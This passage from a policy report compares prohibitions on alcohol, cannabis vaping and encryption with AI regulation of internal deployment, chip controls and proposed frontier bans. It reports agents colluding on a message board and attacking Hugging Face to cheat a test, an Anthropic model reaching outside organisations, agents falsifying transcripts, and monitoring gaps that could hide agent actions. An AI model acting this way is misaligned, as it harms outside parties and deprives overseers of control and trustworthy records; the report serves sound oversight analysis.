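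Estimates differ on how much the ban reduced drinking, and the larger the reduction, the more dangerous alcohol could become before the ban did net harm. If people drank 60% to 70% as much as before, the average drink would have had to do 43% to 67% more harm to cancel the benefit of drinking less. If they drank almost as much as before, a small increase in harm per drink would have been enough.

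### Poisoned drink

Prohibition had a composition effect, driving most brewers and distillers out of business and leaving the trade to people with no brand to protect. Americans also turned to stronger drink. Thornton argues in a Cato Institute paper that they drank more spirits than before the ban, even though they drank less alcohol overall.

Some of the added danger came from enforcement. Industrial alcohol remained legal, but manufacturers had to make it undrinkable. Bootleggers learned to purify it, so in the mid-1920s federal officials required much more methanol, a poison that is very hard to remove. The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019) quotes the assistant Treasury secretary in charge of Prohibition as saying that drinkers on the fringes of society were dying off fast. If the result was a sober America, he said,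 "a good job will have been done".

In October 1928, 33 people died in Manhattan in three days, most of them from wood alcohol. Time's *No Beverage* blamed sellers of a cheap drink called "smoke" for suddenly switching from ordinary alcohol to wood alcohol. Buyers had no way to notice the change.

Nobody has a reliable national total of deaths from poisonous alcohol during Prohibition. The census recorded 369 deaths from wood or denatured alcohol in 1920 and little change in the rate over the next few years. Later estimates run from 1,600 to 11,700 deaths a year, but their methods are unclear. Officials had reason to play down the problem, and opponents of the ban had reason to exaggerate it.

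In the early years of Prohibition, ordinary drinking killed far more people than poisoned alcohol did. Press Association's *Prohibition in America*, a news report from January 1925, says that deaths from wood alcohol in New York City rose from ten in 1910 to fourteen in 1922, while deaths from alcoholism fell from 621 to 226. Wartime limits on alcohol had already reduced drinking before 1920, so the ban doesn't account for the whole fall, and the figures predate the stronger methanol rule. Even so, poisonings would have had to increase enormously to outweigh a fall of nearly 400 deaths.

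### The ginger paralysis

The worst case of adulteration disabled many people but killed few. Jamaica ginger, or "jake", was a patent remedy for indigestion and headaches that was about 70% alcohol. Under Prohibition, pharmacies could sell only the official recipe, which contained so much ginger resin that the authorities considered it undrinkable. *The Public Health Service and Jamaica Ginger Paralysis in the 1930s* (Parascandola, 1995) describes how illegal producers replaced most of the resin with milder ingredients and sold the result under the official label.

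In early 1930 people in the South and Midwest began to lose the use of their feet and then their hands. Two doctors in Oklahoma connected the illness with jake. Most victims had emptied their two-ounce bottles, but investigators collected thirteen samples. Government scientists then showed that a cheap industrial chemical, which someone had used in place of the resin, caused the same paralysis in animals. The epidemic affected tens of thousands of people, and a victims' association claimed 35,000 members.

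Nearly all the poisoned bottles came from one firm, Hub Products of Boston. Its president, Harry Gross, first got a suspended sentence by blaming New York bootleggers, who may never have existed. He went to prison only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gathered evidence that he had mixed the poison himself.

The ban gave Gross his market and his reason to disguise the drink. But the food and drug law of 1906 didn't require companies to test even legal medicines before selling them. In 1937 a legal medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than a hundred people because its maker had dissolved the drug in a toxic liquid. The FDA gained the power to demand evidence of safety in 1938. Before then, a legal seller of ginger extract could have made the same mistake as Gross, though with less reason to tamper with the recipe.

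### What happened when alcohol became legal again

After repeal in December 1933, some states kept their own bans on alcohol, and many let counties or cities vote on whether to allow it. Jacks and colleagues used these differences to study death rates in 946 cities between 1933 and 1936. They took the change in death rates in cities that allowed alcohol sales and subtracted the change in cities that stayed dry. This removes the effects of fixed differences between cities, such as religion, and of national trends, such as economic recovery.

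After legalisation, the homicide rate fell by about 14.7% relative to dry cities. Deaths from "other accidents" fell by 10.1%, but that category includes lightning strikes and venomous animals as well as poisonings, so the study doesn't show how many of the deaths involved bad drink. When the researchers compared cities only within the same state and year, the estimate for accidents stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

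They calculate that repeal prevented 3,418 urban deaths a year. Jacks and colleagues had earlier estimated that it caused 4,493 additional infant deaths a year, presumably because more pregnant women drank. On these numbers, repeal caused about 1,100 more deaths a year than it prevented, so the ban had reduced total deaths even though it made the drink supply more dangerous.

The difference between the two effects is small, and the adult figure covers only cities while the infant figure covers the whole country. If repeal also prevented 1,100 adult deaths a year on farms and in small towns, the two effects would cancel out. But three years is too short for heavier drinking to show up as liver disease, so the figures may miss some of the harm from repeal.

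### The vaping outbreak of 2019

In the summer of 2019 American doctors began to see patients, many of them young, with sudden and severe lung injuries. By 18 February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 2,807 cases that led to hospital admission or death, including 68 deaths. Most patients had vaped liquids containing THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. Of those who told investigators where they got these products, 78% named only informal sources, such as friends and dealers, and 16% named only commercial ones.

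Investigators suspected vitamin E acetate, an oily additive that some illicit sellers used to stretch their cannabis oil. It is harmless on the skin and in food supplements but not in the lungs. CDC scientists and their colleagues tested lung fluid from 51 patients and 99 healthy volunteers, and found the additive in 48 of the patients and none of the volunteers. The agency concluded that the additive was strongly linked to the outbreak but could not rule out that other chemicals contributed.

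*Association of State Marijuana Legalization Policies for Medical and Recreational Use* (Wing, Bradford and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2020) examined whether legal sales had protected people. The researchers sorted the fifty states and Washington, DC by their law on 1 January 2019, before the outbreak. "Recreational" states had at least one shop open to any adult, "medical" states allowed cannabis only for patients, and the others prohibited it. The CDC published a range of case rates for each state, so the researchers used the midpoint.

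| State law | Average cases per million people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational sales | 1.7 | 0.3 to 3.1 |
| Medical sales only | 8.8 | 5.1 to 12.5 |
| Prohibited | 8.1 | 4.1 to 12.0 |

A state of five million people would therefore have about 40 cases under prohibition and eight or nine with recreational shops. The share of people who used e-cigarettes was similar in all three groups, and adjusting for it left the results almost unchanged. *E-cigarette or vaping product use–associated lung injury and state-level cannabis policies* (Smith and Goniewicz, 2020) counted cases per cannabis user instead of per resident, which matters because legal states may have more users. There were 5.19 cases per 100,000 users in recreational states and 15.89 in states with no legal access, a smaller gap but still threefold.

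Both studies compare states at a single point in time, so any other difference between the groups of states could explain the result. Wing and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that some states may have reported cases more completely than others. The most serious rival explanation is geography, because only seven states had recreational shops by the start of 2019, and six of them were in the West. Abigail Friedman, a Yale researcher whom Potts quotes on the medical site Consultant360, noted that states with many cases were close together, which fits a bad product sold in one region. States with similar laws also had very different case rates. *The inverse association of state cannabis vaping prevalence* (2022) gives about two cases per million in Oklahoma and 59 in North Dakota, though both states allowed only medical cannabis.

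States that allowed only medical cannabis did no better than states with a complete ban, which is a problem for the view that legal supply protects people. One possible reason is that ordinary users in the medical states still bought from dealers. Some of the medical laws may even have added to the danger. Several states allowed THC liquids but not cannabis for smoking, and Friedman suggested that smokers there might have switched to vaping, partly to avoid detection, and so been exposed to the contaminated liquids, according to Medical Xpress' *Rates of e-cigarette and marijuana use* (2020).

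It is also unclear whether safety testing made the difference in recreational states. Colorado and Washington banned vitamin E acetate from vaping products only after the outbreak had begun, so their earlier rules did not keep it out. Licensed firms may instead have had less reason to dilute their oil, since inspectors knew where to find them. The studies also leave out every other effect of legalisation, such as more people using cannabis, so they can't show which policy does less harm overall.

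### Weak encryption by law

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys are harder to break. In the 1990s the US government limited the strength of encryption in exported software so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages. Exported products that used RSA, the method many secure websites relied on, could have keys of at most 512 bits (Woodfield, 2015, *FREAK Attack*). American companies wanted to sell abroad and had to connect with customers there, so they built a weak "export-grade" option into ordinary browsers and servers alongside the strong one.

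The government largely lifted the limits in 2000, but engineers kept the weak option so that old software would still work. They thought it was harmless because modern browsers no longer requested it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2015) reports that Apache, a widely used server program, added a built-in setting for export-grade connections in 2005.

On 3 March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker make some browsers and servers fall back on the weak encryption. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily for servers that still accepted it. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of servers with browser-trusted certificates accepted it, about five million machines, as did 9.6% of the million most popular domains. According to *Attack of the week* (2015), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering,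 the affected sites included those of the White House, the FBI's tip page and the National Security Agency, whose spying the limits were meant to help.

A related flaw, Logjam, followed in May. It affected 8.4% of the popular sites that offered secure connections and 3% to 5% of all servers with trusted certificates. These figures are for machines at risk, and nobody knows how many people, if any, lost data because of either flaw.

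Legal companies, rather than a black market, sold the less safe product because the law required it, and their customers at home ended up with the same weakness. Anyone could read the code of much of the software, yet it took about fifteen years for someone to discover that the old option was dangerous. Bhargavan, one of the discoverers, said in a talk that "Obsolete crypto can bite you decades later".

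After outsiders found FREAK, the share of trusted servers at risk dropped from 36.7% to 6.5% in about a week. Most of the affected sites relied on a few large content delivery networks, which could fix thousands of sites at once. Among the most popular domains, whose owners often had to fix their own servers, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

### From bootleggers to large projects

| | Alcohol | Cannabis vaping | Encryption |
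|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the restricted product | Bootleggers and disguised medicines | Mostly informal sellers | The same legal companies |
| Effect on the amount in use | Fell, by a disputed amount | Not measured | No sign of a fall |
| Added danger | Poisoned drink, more homicides | Three to five times as many injuries without legal shops | A weak option that outlived the rule |
| Effect on total harm | Probably lower, by a thin margin | Unknown | Unknown, since intelligence gains are secret |

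Bans on alcohol and drugs struggle because new sellers can easily replace the ones the police arrest. During Prohibition, anyone could bottle spirits, and millions of people wanted to buy them. A nuclear weapons plant or an advanced computing project needs rare specialists and expensive equipment, so replacing one that is shut down may take years. A ban on such projects could therefore reduce the amount of work by much more than Prohibition reduced drinking, and the danger per project could then rise further before total harm increased.

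Gross also never had to drink what he mixed. Scientists in a hidden laboratory are usually the first people an accident would hurt, and their sponsor wants a product that works, so they have reasons to be careful that a bootlegger lacks. People living nearby can still be harmed, as the Sverdlovsk leak showed.

In other ways, the comparison with consumer goods makes hidden work look safer than it is. Doctors identified jake as the cause of the paralysis soon after it appeared, and vitamin E acetate came under suspicion within months of the first lung injuries. Both times, many customers fell ill in similar ways and told their doctors what they had taken. A secret project has no customers, so a fault could stay hidden until it caused a disaster. A contagious virus can also spread far beyond the laboratory that released it, whereas a bad batch of drink harms only the people who drink it.

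With thousands of cases, researchers can compare states and estimate how much more dangerous illegal supply is. But an average from vaping liquids would also be almost useless for predicting the outcome of three or four hidden projects, because one careless manager could decide it.

Under the methanol rule, officials made illegal alcohol more dangerous in the hope of deterring people from drinking it, which harmed those who still drank it. This is a closer parallel to weapons programmes, where Feaver and Niou made a similar complaint about how the non-proliferation system treats states that build weapons anyway.

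Of the three cases, encryption is most like a large technical project, because a few expert firms built the products and the rule set a technical limit on legal work. But key length was itself the safety feature, so limiting it made every exported product less secure. A limit on a reactor's power or a weapon's size would remove a safeguard only if builders had to give up some protection to stay under the limit, or if a design made for the limit stayed in use after the rule ended.

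## How existing AI rules affect the testing of unreleased and foreign models

Current AI laws allow companies to develop powerful models, and most of the duties they impose begin when a company offers a model to customers. Until then, the company's own staff can use the model under much lighter rules. If these laws have led companies to keep models internal for longer, then even mild restrictions can make AI work harder for outsiders to see. But companies might have kept them internal anyway, in which case the laws only fail to cover work that was already hidden.

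### What developers test, and when

Before releasing a model, a large developer usually tests whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, and how easily users can bypass its safeguards. The company publishes some of the results when the model comes out. According to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), many company safety policies focus on testing before release, as did earlier work by outside evaluators, including METR. Manufacturers also test cars and toys before selling them, because these products mainly endanger the people who buy them.

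AI models can do harm once employees start using them, even if the public never does. A developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic's staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it. In early 2026 METR estimated that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

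The versions of AI models that companies use internally often have fewer safeguards than the released ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies use for research. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code or start training new models, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

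Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, expects companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally first. Its *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the governance of these internal systems a "critical blind spot". Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system has no customers to complain about it and no independent researchers studying it, so a regulator learns only what the company chooses or is obliged to report.

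Companies can reasonably argue that a model used only by known employees in a controlled setting needs fewer safeguards against misuse than one offered to anonymous customers. But that argument doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### The European Union's law and the break-ins

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service.

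Two incidents from the summer of 2026 have made that exemption important. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily. The Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and demanded more, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Among other things, the office asks developers whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

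Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes both sides of the dispute from the Euronews article. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, thinks the Act clearly excludes testing and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not police the testing phase, but argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

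Governments usually regulate a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses before anything escapes. On the official's reading, the Act would apply to an AI test only after an accident, which is a weakness in the official's position. The threat of a fine would give companies a reason to be careful, but nobody outside would check their precautions beforehand.

Pistillo sets out a broader reading under which the Act would apply earlier. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, including by supplying them for its "own use". Under an introductory passage of the Act, a model also counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and access to do useful work, so most models that staff rely on would be covered before they reached customers.

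There are good arguments against this reading. The same passage excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Another provision exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. To interpret "scientific", Pistillo looks to EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale research under controlled conditions from work to develop a product. By analogy, a model built to study deception would be exempt, but one that helps design the company's next model would not.

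The dispute over Hugging Face may therefore depend on what else OpenAI was doing with the models. If it was only testing them, Scannell's argument is strong. If staff already used them for ordinary work, the broader reading would have brought them under the Act before the escape. In that case, OpenAI's duties could also cover the test, because Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land count a model's life from the start of its main training run. OpenAI could also point out that the break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

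The Commission has not settled any of this. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open in December or January.

Even if the Commission won, it might not learn much about internal models. Kwon and Casper point out that the EU's code of practice requires a detailed report on a model's abilities only when a developer places it on the market. Before then, officials mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures and notice of serious incidents. They would learn more only if internal use counted as placing a model on the market.

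### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model, including the risk that it evades oversight. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of these assessments every quarter. Both laws also require public reports, but only when a company releases a model.

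Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026. The penalties in the last row come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Report on internal risks | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
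| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Register of large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | Yes, for those who handle safety incidents | No |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

Under New York's law, officials get news sooner and learn which companies to watch, while California's law makes it safer for insiders to speak up. Both require a risk assessment before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. Officials receive summaries rather than test data, and neither law provides for an independent check of those summaries. The penalties are also small compared with Europe's, where a company with $10 billion in yearly sales could owe $300 million.

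If models spend two months in internal use before release, about one in three will start and finish that period between two of the quarterly reports. Officials would learn of those models' internal use only after customers had access to them.

Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model matter enough to disclose. A model retrained daily can change a lot in small steps. If its success rate on a dangerous task rose each day by 1% of the previous day's rate, it would go from 20% to just over 36% in sixty days, though no single change would look important.

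Neither incident deadline would have helped officials stop the Hugging Face attack. The agents began cooperating on 8 July and started the attack on the 11th. Many of their runs ended on the 12th, and activity on their message board dropped sharply late on the 13th. A report within 72 hours would probably have arrived after the attack was over, though it could have warned other companies.

A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code and model weights. It would penalise developers who release a model without complying, but it has no comparable penalty for models they keep internal. Officials would also have to know that an internal model existed before they could ask for it.

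### What outsiders found at OpenAI

The most detailed public evidence on how a company oversees its unreleased models came out after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on a message board they set up, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake, and agents given the impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

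A safety test therefore caused the accident. Better containment might have prevented it, but more testing of the same kind could have led to more attacks. Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to contain modified bacteria to find out whether containment was necessary.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unedited transcripts of the agents' work and invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the evidence. But OpenAI set the scope, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later intrusion into its own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for their analysis.

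The material was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained small passages that agents had falsified. Outside reviewers of AI must therefore consider that the system under investigation may have altered the records, a problem the inspectors at Fort Detrick or Chernobyl never faced.

A second exercise looked at how OpenAI monitors its agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe working from 21 July to 11 August with access to the company's code and about a dozen of its staff. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and published a short account. They found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws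 in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

The monitoring also did not cover everything. Cross (2026) reports in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* that METR estimated monitoring could reach 99.2% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal coding tool. For agents using another internal channel, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. If the monitors caught nine out of ten harmful actions in the traffic they covered, they would catch between 68% and 85% of all harmful actions on that channel. An agent that deliberately used the unmonitored part would be caught less often than these averages suggest.

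OpenAI responded that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this claim. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described several layers of automated checks, with people responding to the findings. Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on 21 July, so their results can't show how well the newer version works.

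Other AI companies have had problems like OpenAI's. METR (2026) had already found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring in March, though none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. According to The Decoder, METR has also recorded dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

### Did the rules cause the gaps?

There is no direct evidence that AI laws have moved testing out of public view. OpenAI was already holding back GPT-4 in 2022, about two years before the EU adopted its AI Act. If legal duties that apply at release were making companies hold models back, the delay before release should have grown since then. It averaged two months in early 2026, compared with six for GPT-4. Comparing one model with an average is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that the laws lengthened the delay.

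Secrecy and competition explain the gaps better. Kokotajlo expected companies to hide AGI from rivals while using it to speed up their own research, and the same motives apply to today's best models. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning in the published report. No law required that limit. Competition also gives companies a reason to release models early, since an unreleased model earns nothing from customers. This may be why the delay before release isn't longer.

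The laws could still discourage companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins themselves, and both may now face formal investigations and fines. Another company that found its agents attacking an outside party might keep quiet. Wijk and colleagues saw a similar risk in their own work, because a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in. They write that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their findings.

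This is a mild form of the problem a ban creates when reporting an accident means confessing to a crime. A duty to report can counter it, because hiding an incident then also becomes an offence. But this works only if officials have some chance of discovering what a company left out. In October the EU's scientific advisers were already worried that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews article.

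A company might also move internal work to another country. On Pistillo's reading, the EU Act would cover a foreign developer's internal system once staff in Europe used it or its results. The simplest way to keep that system outside the Act would be to give European staff an older model. This is conjecture, and there is no evidence that any company has done it. Comparing the models available to a company's American and European offices would show whether it had.

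### Who can test a model that nobody can buy

One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was what OpenAI calls a "highly persistent internal model". Ordinary researchers could not buy access to it, and the investigators could read its transcripts but not question it. How a company makes a model available largely determines how many people can look for faults in it.

| Who has the model | Who can test it | Main limit on the testing |
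|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Employees and invited outsiders | The company chooses the outsiders and what they see |
| Selected customers | The same people, plus those customers | Customers test mainly for their own purposes |
| Anyone with an account | Independent researchers and the public | The company can block users or change the model |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Everyone, including foreign governments | The developer can't recall a faulty model |

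Each step down the table adds both testers and people who could misuse the model. Keeping a dangerous hacking model from the public may therefore reduce total risk even though fewer people test it. The company's staff are still exposed to any remaining faults, as is anyone whose computers the model can reach from inside the company.

Some of the lost testing is easy to restore. A developer could give a few dozen independent researchers monitored access to a withheld model. Kokotajlo proposed a larger version of this for internal models generally. But the company would choose the researchers, and even METR, which did not accept payment for its investigation, depends on good relations with the companies it examines. A regulator could appoint the testers instead, if the law gave it access to models before release.

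An export rule on AI models, rather than on chips, would exclude foreign testers along with foreign customers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has tested American models before release, would then need an exemption. Governments could write one fairly easily for a close ally, but foreign universities that now find faults in public models would probably not get one.

### Chip controls and Chinese developers

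Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The controls don't ban Chinese AI development, but they could reduce safety testing in two ways. Chinese developers short of chips might use them for training instead of testing, and hostility between the governments might keep Western evaluators out of Chinese companies.

A shortage of chips could plausibly discourage safety testing, but the effect is hard to measure. Wijk and colleagues received free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for one short investigation. That is about 7% of the roughly $5.6 million that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, gave as the cost of the final training run for its V3 model. A company short of chips might be reluctant to spend that much on a similar investigation. But the two figures count costs differently, and ordinary safety tests need far less computing.

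The best-known outside evidence comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models. In September 2025 it compared several DeepSeek models with American ones and found them much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. They were also far more likely to answer harmful requests when testers used a common trick to get round their safeguards. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so it is not neutral, but anyone can download the models and repeat its tests.

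These results show that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not why. DeepSeek may have tested too little, or found the problems and released the models anyway. Its customers and government may also have cared more about other things. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require companies to assess generative AI services offered to the public, with much of the attention on forbidden political content. Like most duties in Western laws, those rules don't apply to models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public.

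Researchers cannot compare DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, before and after the chip controls of October 2022, because both companies were founded in 2023. A better comparison would be with developers such as France's Mistral, which also publishes model weights but can buy American chips. If Mistral's models had safeguards as weak as those in the Chinese models, a shortage of chips would be an unlikely explanation for the weakness.

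Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety, follows what Chinese companies and researchers do about these risks. In July 2025, it and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI. The framework shows that Chinese researchers know the main methods of safety testing and can write about them openly. It is not evidence that companies use those methods, or that the chip controls changed how much they test.

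In one respect, outsiders can examine Chinese models more easily than American ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models, so a foreign government can test them without permission, while OpenAI's internal model was available only on OpenAI's terms. But outsiders can learn little from published weights about what a developer does before release, and a Chinese company could also keep its best model internal.

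The November 2026 rule on renting chips could make AI development in China harder for foreign governments to monitor. Operators of foreign data centres know who their customers are and roughly how much computing they use. If Chinese developers move to data centres at home, foreign governments will lose this information, but they can still test the finished models as long as the companies keep publishing them.

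## Whether a ban on frontier AI would produce hidden and poorly tested projects

Most AI laws in force in 2026 let companies develop whatever models they like. Since the summer of 2026, politicians, company leaders and researchers have proposed limits on development itself, mainly for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time. Nobody has yet enforced such a limit, so there are no illegal AI projects to examine. Any forecast depends on what the proposals would forbid, how easily someone could hide the forbidden work, and who would still be testing AI afterwards.

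### What safety research would stay legal

The broadest American proposal is the Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, announced on 3 September 2026. It would ban superintelligence and any system that someone could easily modify to match human ability across a broad range of mental tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written rules. The agency would supervise the destruction of banned systems and monitor frontier systems at every stage, which should include the internal use that current laws mostly miss.

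The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for safety research. Companies could presumably keep testing existing models, since the pause applies to development. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, which would require testing for them. It is less clear whether researchers could retrain a model to find out how easily it becomes dangerous. That is a useful safety experiment, but it could create the kind of system the bill forbids. The full text might settle this, but the sponsors had not released it when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

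AI company leaders want a slowdown instead of a ban. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace worldwide so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and for independent auditors to check the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among those who agreed (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Their agreement took nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

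A slowdown of this kind would leave all safety research legal, but it would need cooperation among rivals and some government regulation. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's resistance as obstacles.

Dean and Larsen, who worked on Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, have since described how a company could prove that it was slowing down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that each company log what its chips are doing and let auditors check the records. In its example, the share of computing power used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% serves customers. The remaining 29% could include much more safety testing than companies do now.

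Such a scheme is weak because it limits the share of computing power a company can use for capability research, not the amount. Cutting that share from 66 to 20 percent reduces capability research by a factor of 3.3, but a company that doubled its total computing power every year would be back to its old level in about 21 months. Auditors would have to lower the permitted share as the company grew, or the slowdown would end even if the company followed the rules.

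The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations but leave existing models in use and allow exemptions for safety evaluations. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that people in both countries would also keep the AI they already use under a joint American and Chinese pause. Researchers could study existing models indefinitely, but they would have no stronger ones to study, the loss that Belrose predicted.

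| Proposal | What it would stop | Safety research it would leave legal |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development until a regulator has rules | Probably tests of existing models, otherwise unclear |
| Company leaders' slowdown | Nothing outright | All of it |
| Treaty limit on training | Large training runs, and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable | Tests of existing models, small training runs and exempted evaluations |

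Allowing safety research during a slowdown could matter a great deal. One of Plan A's designers guesses that the world would have a 95% chance of a great future after a ten-year slowdown run as the plan proposes, with safety research continuing on steadily better models. The same person guesses 50% for a ten-year slowdown that only caps computing power, with no exception for safety work, and 20% for no slowdown. These are rough guesses by someone who helped write the plan, but that person expects even the simple cap, the version most likely to hold back safety research, to be better than no slowdown.

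Exemptions also make an agreement harder to reach. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, thinks a plain halt is easier to design than a system that also lets safety research continue and approves further steps. International evaluators would struggle to judge a new model without seeing algorithms that governments and companies want to keep secret. Negotiators may therefore settle for a plain halt, which allows the least testing, and postpone decisions about safety research and further steps. Carlsmith warns that if some developers escape the halt, the postponed questions could become urgent quite quickly.

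### Why a frontier project is hard to hide

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI. A few factories make virtually all the high-end chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Inspectors monitoring these factories could count new chips before anyone shipped them. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres.

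Barnett thinks so few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them for a secret programme without others noticing. The Soviet biological programme could hide 60,000 staff partly because the state controlled where they lived and what they published. Many AI researchers publish widely and work abroad, so their absence would be obvious if a government tried to hide them in the same way.

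Governments have accepted intrusive inspection before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Military data centres would be the hardest to inspect, and a state that refused inspection could not prove that they were harmless. Barnett suggests that satellite images, electricity supplies and chip sales records could partly make up for missing inspections.

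Soon after a ban, a hidden project as large as today's leading companies therefore looks very unlikely, but a smaller one looks quite possible. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) found from Chinese government records, trade data and company data that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China after years of Western export controls. Barnett adds that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast, although most AI chips are still in American data centres.

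The risk to a ban depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. For illustration, suppose the world has 20 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The remaining 200,000 would be twice the larger of Barnett's two figures for training a frontier model. Those chips would pose little threat if they were scattered among thousands of owners, but a government that had collected half of them could train a frontier model.

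### How a compute threshold wears out

A compute threshold is a legal limit on the computation used to train a model. It works only while training a dangerous model takes more computation than the limit, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

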